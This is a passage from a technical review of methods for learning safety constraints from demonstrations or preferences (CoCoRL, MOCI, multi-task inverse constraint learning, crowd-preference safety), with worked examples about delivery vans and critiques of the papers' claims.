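| From one task | 15 | 7 |
| From ten tasks separately, then averaged | 16 | 6 |
| From ten tasks separately, then taking the strictest | 33 | 10 |
| From ten tasks together | 0 | 0 |

The last three rows use the same demonstrations, so the improvement comes from training on them together. A network trained on one task has no data showing that another expert walked through the cells it forbids, and averaging ten such networks does not fix this. However, the test used only the ten goals that experts reached in the training demonstrations.

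Kim and colleagues offer two theoretical results about new tasks. The first gives strict conditions for identifying the cost function exactly. There must be as many different experts as state-action pairs, the constraint must restrict every expert, and no expert can be equivalent to a mixture of the others. A grid of 36 cells with 4 actions would need 144 such experts. Kim and colleagues call exact recovery a "red herring" on realistic problems and prefer the second result, which assumes that tasks are drawn at random from some distribution. The number of tasks the learner needs then grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints. With enough tasks, the learner is on average nearly as safe as the experts and earns nearly as much reward, though it may still be unsafe on a rare task.

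This second result does not require optimal experts for either safety or reward. When the researchers added random noise to the experts' actions in two single-task tests, the learner earned more reward than the experts and was about as safe.

*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* explains that a learned constraint can include both failure states and states from which failure is unavoidable. Experts avoid both whatever their goals, so adding tasks under the same dynamics cannot separate the two.

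The method also depends on knowing every task's reward, because step 1 maximises it. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* adopts the multi-task formulation and keeps this requirement, as does other later work. A log of ordinary car journeys doesn't meet the requirement, because nobody has recorded what each driver wanted.

### A safe set without a reward

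Lindner and colleagues avoid the problem by not estimating any reward. Their method, Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL), learns from several experts who satisfy the same constraints but may have different goals. It uses only the facts that the experts' behaviour is safe and that mixtures of safe behaviour are also safe.

Write F(π) for the feature expectations of a policy π. CoCoRL assumes that every cost is a weighted sum of known features, so a policy's expected total cost is J_c(π) = w·F(π) for some unknown weights w. Now take two safe policies, π₁ and π₂, and toss a biased coin before each trip, following π₁ with probability q and π₂ otherwise. The feature expectations of this mixture are qF(π₁) + (1 − q)F(π₂), so its expected cost is

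qJ_c(π₁) + (1 − q)J_c(π₂) ≤ qε + (1 − q)ε = ε.

The mixture satisfies the constraint, even though the learner doesn't know w or ε. The argument works for any number of constraints at once. It also applies to any other policy with the same feature expectations, since the cost depends only on those expectations.

CoCoRL uses the convex hull of the experts' feature expectations as its safe set. The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages. For points on a plane, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them.

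In an invented example, a city allows each delivery van an average of at most 4 minutes a day in a park and 3 minutes a day in a school street. Let x and y be a van's average minutes in each. The observer knows that these two features may matter but does not know the limits, and sees three vans with averages of (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 3). Their convex hull is a triangle:

x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0 and x/4 + y/3 ≤ 1.

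A van with averages of (2, 1.5) is on the edge of the triangle, because 2/4 + 1.5/3 = 1, so CoCoRL accepts it. One way to get these averages is to toss a fair coin each morning and copy either the van that uses the park or the van that uses the school street. A van with averages of (4, 3) is within both of the city's limits, but CoCoRL rejects it because 4/4 + 3/3 = 2. The triangle covers half of the true safe set.

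To use the safe set for a new task, CoCoRL turns each edge of the hull into a constraint. The sloping edge becomes a cost of 1/4 for each minute in the park and 1/3 for each minute in the school street, with a threshold of 1. An ordinary constrained learning algorithm can then maximise any new reward under these constraints. If each minute in either place gives a reward of 1, the learner spends 4 minutes in the park for a total reward of 4, but the true limits would have allowed 7.

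With many demonstrations, the hull can have a huge number of edges. CoCoRL therefore adds demonstrations one at a time, choosing the one furthest outside the current hull, and stops when the rest are close to it. Leaving out a demonstration can only shrink the safe set, so it does not weaken the guarantee.

### What the theorems guarantee

Theorem 1 states that every policy in the hull is safe. The experts must be safe, but they do not have to be optimal or even sensible. Most ICRL methods, by contrast, need an expert who pursues some reward reasonably well.

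The demonstrations must be safe, though. If a fourth van broke the rules and averaged 8 minutes in the park, the hull would stretch to (8, 0) and the learner could spend twice the permitted time there. The features must also express every constraint. If the city banned parking on a bridge but time on the bridge was not a feature, a van could park there all day without leaving the hull. In an environment with finitely many states and actions, using the frequency of every state-action pair as a feature guarantees that no necessary feature is missing.

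Corollary 1 shows that, without further assumptions, no method can accept policies outside the hull and still guarantee safety, so (4, 3) must be rejected. For any policy outside the hull, some set of constraints and rewards makes all the demonstrations optimal and that policy unsafe. In the example, the city's real rule might be x/4 + y/3 ≤ 1, with drivers who are indifferent between all the permitted options. The three vans would fit this rule, but (4, 3) would break it.

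If the observer also knew that one driver wanted as much time as possible in the park, that another wanted as much as possible in the school street, and that the city sets a separate limit for each place, they could infer the limits of 4 and 3 and conclude that (4, 3) is safe. Kim and colleagues require this kind of knowledge.

CoCoRL can sometimes also prove that a policy is unsafe, if the experts are optimal for rewards that are linear in the features and none of them is indifferent between all the demonstrations. Suppose a fourth van averages (4, 3). Any such reward that makes (4, 3) the best of the four demonstrations makes (5, 4) even better. The driver would therefore have chosen (5, 4) if it were allowed, so it must be unsafe. (5, 3) remains uncertain, because the driver may care only about the school street and gain nothing from a fifth minute in the park. Lindner and colleagues suggest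 that such uncertain policies could guide a learner that asks for more demonstrations.

#### Convergence

As the number of experts grows, the hull should grow to include everything the learner needs. Theorem 3 proves this under three assumptions:

- The rewards of the experts and of the new task are linear in the features.
- Every expert is optimal.
- The new task's reward comes from the same distribution as the experts' rewards.

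A linear reward always has an optimal permitted policy at a corner of the true safe set. There are finitely many corners, and each optimal expert normally reveals one. Corners that aren't optimal for any expert may remain unknown, but they won't be optimal for a new task from the same distribution either.

The true safe set for the vans is a rectangle with four corners. If each corner is equally likely to be the best one, then after nine experts there is less than a 10 per cent chance that the best corner for a new task is one no expert has shown. The general bound in Theorem 3 requires 146 experts because it allows for some corners being rare. The number of corners can grow roughly as n^(d/2) for n constraints and d features.

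Theorem 4 extends the result to experts who are more likely to choose better policies but don't always choose the best one. It is useful mainly as a statement about the limit, since the formula requires about 1.8 billion demonstrations for the same four corners with two features, γ = 0.9 and β = 1. The proof also assigns each corner a positive probability, which makes sense if experts choose from a finite list of policies. If they choose from a continuous range, the hull approaches the corners without reaching them.

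In practice, the learner must estimate each expert's feature expectations from recorded trajectories. Theorem 5 allows for estimation error with a small tolerance on the constraints, but the learner needs many trajectories from each expert, and more for a tighter tolerance. One day in a van's log, for example, is weak evidence about its daily average. A stricter version keeps only the policies that would be in the hull for every plausible value of the averages, but that set can be empty when there is little data.

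### Grid and driving experiments

Lindner and colleagues first tested CoCoRL on 10-by-10 grids with 20 goal cells and 10 cells that the agent could visit only a limited number of times. They compared it with three versions of IRL. Each learned a penalty from all the experts and added it to the new task's reward, and one also received the experts' true rewards. Another baseline stored the demonstrated policies and picked the one that earned the highest reward on the new task.

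Across 100 random seeds, CoCoRL always returned safe policies and approached the best safe reward as demonstrations accumulated. This was true for the original tasks, for new goal cells, and when movement changed from unreliable to reliable. The IRL versions generally broke the constraints even when given the experts' rewards, as one would expect from Proposition 2.

The stored policies performed exactly as well as CoCoRL until the movement changed, when they became unsafe. They tied because the features on these grids were the frequencies of all state-action pairs, so every reward was linear in the features and highest at a corner of the hull, and every corner is a demonstration. With such detailed features, CoCoRL can do no better on a new task than the best expert in its demonstrations.

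Kim and colleagues criticise the method on these grounds, arguing that a learner that replays past behaviour cannot generalise meaningfully and may do very badly on a new task. Liu and colleagues likewise describe CoCoRL as treating all unseen behaviour as unsafe. With coarser features, however, behaviour can be new even when its feature expectations are not, and the driving experiment relies on this.

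A simulated car approached a junction where it could turn left, turn right or go straight on. Drivers differed in their destinations and in their preferences for speed and heading. Four constraints limited how often each hazard could occur:

| Hazard | Highest permitted share of steps |
|---|---|
| Exceeding the speed limit | 20% |
| Driving too close to another car | 20% |
| Colliding | 5% |
| Leaving the road | 10% |

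The researchers generated the demonstrations by optimising a driving controller for different rewards under these limits. In one test, all the demonstrations were left or right turns, and the new task was to drive straight on. In another, the surrounding traffic changed from defensive to aggressive.

With about 200 demonstrations, CoCoRL's policies earned high rewards in all the settings. With fewer, the hull was small and the search for a policy inside it sometimes failed. The car then switched to a fallback controller, which stopped before the junction and earned no reward. CoCoRL's safety record includes these runs, but every policy the search found inside the hull was also truly safe. IRL earned decent rewards and mostly avoided crashes, but its cars broke speed limits and followed too closely, especially after the task changed. The stored policies could not go straight on, and they were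 unsafe in aggressive traffic.

The transfer to going straight on depended on which features the researchers chose beforehand. The simulator provided nine, including one for each destination, but they built the hull from only the four hazards. If they had included the feature for going straight on, it would have been zero in every demonstration, and the hull would have forbidden the new task. They say that CoCoRL also works with all nine features but needs more varied demonstrations. CoCoRL found the limits on the four hazards, but someone still has to decide which features reflect a driver's preferences and which might be constrained.

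The researchers also varied the number of features and constraints in a simpler problem with a single state. CoCoRL needed more demonstrations when there were more features, but adding constraints made no noticeable difference.

### Was CoCoRL the first?

Park and colleagues inferred goals and constraints from a single demonstration in 2020, and Liu and Zhu fitted a reward and a cost together in 2022. Zhang and colleagues list both among the methods that can handle unknown rewards or dynamics. Lindner and colleagues later wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, CoCoRL was the first algorithm to learn constraints from demonstrations with unknown rewards, which is not literally true given this earlier work. They do discuss the 2020 method of Chou, Ozay and Berenson, which allows for uncertain objectives, but set it aside because it needs known dynamics and does not apply to CMDPs in general.

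The earlier methods all estimate a reward or assume its form, and a mistake in either can lead to errors in the constraint. CoCoRL's safety guarantee doesn't involve a reward, so it avoids this source of error.

### Sorting unlabelled demonstrations into groups

CoCoRL averages each expert's trajectories, so it needs labels showing which trajectories came from the same expert, and real logs may not include them. The method in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (MOCI) takes unlabelled demonstrations and tries to recover the groups, each group's objective, and the states forbidden to all experts.

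The user chooses the number of groups. Group k makes up a share pₖ of the demonstrations and has its own reward weights θₖ, while all groups share one set C of forbidden states. The probability of a permitted trajectory τ with total features φ(τ) is then a mixture of maximum-entropy models:

P(τ) = Σₖ pₖ exp(θₖ·φ(τ)) / Z(C, θₖ).

MOCI looks for the shares, weights and forbidden states that make the demonstrations most probable, by repeating three steps:

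1. **Assign the demonstrations.** For each trajectory, calculate the probability that it came from each group. If two groups are equally common and a trajectory has probability 0.03 in one and 0.01 in the other, it belongs to the former with probability 0.75.
2. **Update the groups.** Set each share to the average of these probabilities. Raise a group's weight for any feature that is more common in its demonstrations than the model predicts, and lower the weight if the feature is less common.
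3. **Search for constraints.** Run Scobee and Sastry's greedy search on the states that no demonstration visits, with the groups' fitted rewards in place of one known reward.

The paper describes the last step as requiring a new constraint to raise the likelihood for all groups, but this requirement excludes very little, because forbidding an unvisited state never makes any group's demonstrations less likely. The algorithm then adds the gains. If a constraint would raise the log-likelihood per demonstration by 1.09 in one group and by nothing in another group of equal size, the average gain is about 0.55, well above a typical threshold of 0.05. MOCI would accept the constraint on the evidence of one group, whose members could just as well be avoiding the state because they all dislike it.

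#### Results on small grids

The researchers tested MOCI on grids with grass, rocks, water and ordinary ground. Two kinds of expert travelled from the top-left corner to the bottom-right. One preferred grass and the other rocks, and neither could enter the water. MOCI received 20 shuffled demonstrations, ten from each kind.

On a 5-by-5 grid, MOCI's constraints had a mean squared error of 0.027, compared with 0.25 for a greedy search with a known reward and 0.36 for Anwar and colleagues' classifier. If each cell either has a constraint or does not, these errors amount to about 0.7, 6 and 9 wrong cells out of 25. MOCI took more than twice as long as the greedy search but was about 13 times as fast as the classifier.

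Another test in the same paper suggests that the groups are not the reason for this. The researchers ran MOCI with one group instead of two on the same mixed demonstrations, using 50 random sets.

| Measure | One group | Two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint error | 0.0267 | 0.0233 |
| Share of inferred constraints that were real | 86% | 87% |
| Share of real constraints found | 94% | 96% |

The difference in error is less than a tenth of a cell, and each version's standard deviation is about ten times that. The version with two groups explained the demonstrations slightly better, but MOCI keeps nearly all of its advantage over the older methods when it treats everyone as the same kind of expert. That advantage probably comes either from fitting the reward to the data, since no single reward fixed in advance could have suited both kinds of expert, or from differences in how the methods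 were set up.

The task may also have been too easy to need groups. Both kinds of expert shared a start and a goal, so their routes were similar. In Kim and colleagues' maze, the goals differed, so variety could help much more.

#### False constraints and the weight on water

On a 6-by-6 grid, MOCI marked the water as forbidden but also marked several ordinary cells that neither kind of expert had visited. The researchers attribute these errors to limited coverage. More demonstrations and a higher threshold reduced them, as in Scobee and Sastry's tests. The researchers call setting the threshold arguably the most critical step in using the method.

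To account for the experts never entering water, MOCI inferred a constraint against it and also gave it a negative reward weight for both kinds of expert. The paper counts the negative weight as a success because the experts avoid water. But the environment made water impassable, so the demonstrations cannot show whether the experts dislike it.

This happens because of the order of the steps. Before MOCI has found any constraints, its model predicts that some experts will cross the water. None do, so step 2 lowers the weight on water in every group. Step 3 then forbids the water cells. From that point, the model predicts no visits to water and the demonstrations contain none, so the gradient for the weight is zero and the weight stays negative. If step 2 had lowered the weight further before the search for constraints began, the model would have predicted almost no visits to water, and forbidding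 it might not have passed the threshold. In that case, MOCI would have attributed the experts' avoidance of water to their rewards instead of a constraint.

This shows that MOCI does not fully capture the argument from variety. According to that argument, a shared rule is the better explanation when many people with different tastes avoid the same thing, because it would be a coincidence if they all disliked it. MOCI's likelihood does not penalise this coincidence, because each group can have any weight on any feature. To capture the argument, a method would need a prior under which one shared rule is more probable than the same dislike in every group.

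As the researchers acknowledge, MOCI also handles only hard constraints and requires the user to know the number of groups. They propose replacing the fixed number with a Dirichlet process, the kind of prior that Park and colleagues used to choose a number of segments.

### Shared rules in the preferences of a crowd

People can reveal a shared rule by judging behaviour as well as by demonstrating it. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, study users who say which of two trajectories they prefer. The users have different goals, unknown to the learner, but all object to the same unsafe states and actions. The reward behind each user's choices is a personal term plus a shared penalty of M for every unsafe step.

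If the penalty M is large enough, every user prefers every safe trajectory to every unsafe one, even though their goals differ. For example, if trajectories last 100 steps and a user's goal is worth between −1 and 1 per step, two trajectories can differ by at most 200 in personal reward, so any M above 200 is enough. Lin and Brown prove that a single reward model trained on unlimited comparisons will then also rank all safe trajectories above all unsafe ones.

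This reward model is still a poor substitute for a constraint. Using it in a new task requires adding it to the new reward, and the result depends heavily on its weight. The model also combines the users' goals with their shared rule. If one kind of user supplies a large enough share of the comparisons, the model's ranking becomes identical to that user's own. In a test where the majority supplied ten times as much data as the others, the learned reward correctly favoured safe behaviour but also overvalued whatever the majority wanted.

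Lin and Brown therefore combine behaviours instead of rewards, as CoCoRL does. From the comparisons, they learn a range of skills, each suited to some of the users, and then train a high-level policy to choose among them for the new task. Since all the users reject unsafe behaviour, the skills should avoid it too. In simulated tasks, this method had much lower safety costs than maximising the task reward alone, and it performed about as well as methods with access to the true safety signal.

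CoCoRL's guarantee does not carry over to the high-level policy, despite their resemblance. A CoCoRL mixture can choose one safe policy at the start and follow it to the end, whereas the high-level policy can switch skills along the way. Switching can break a limit on a total. A van that copies one driver's park visits in the morning and another's school-street visits in the afternoon could average (4, 3), which would be unsafe if the city's rule were x/4 + y/3 ≤ 1. For bans on particular states and actions, the main case Lin and Brown consider, switching is safe only if each skill still avoids them when it starts from wherever the previous skill stopped.
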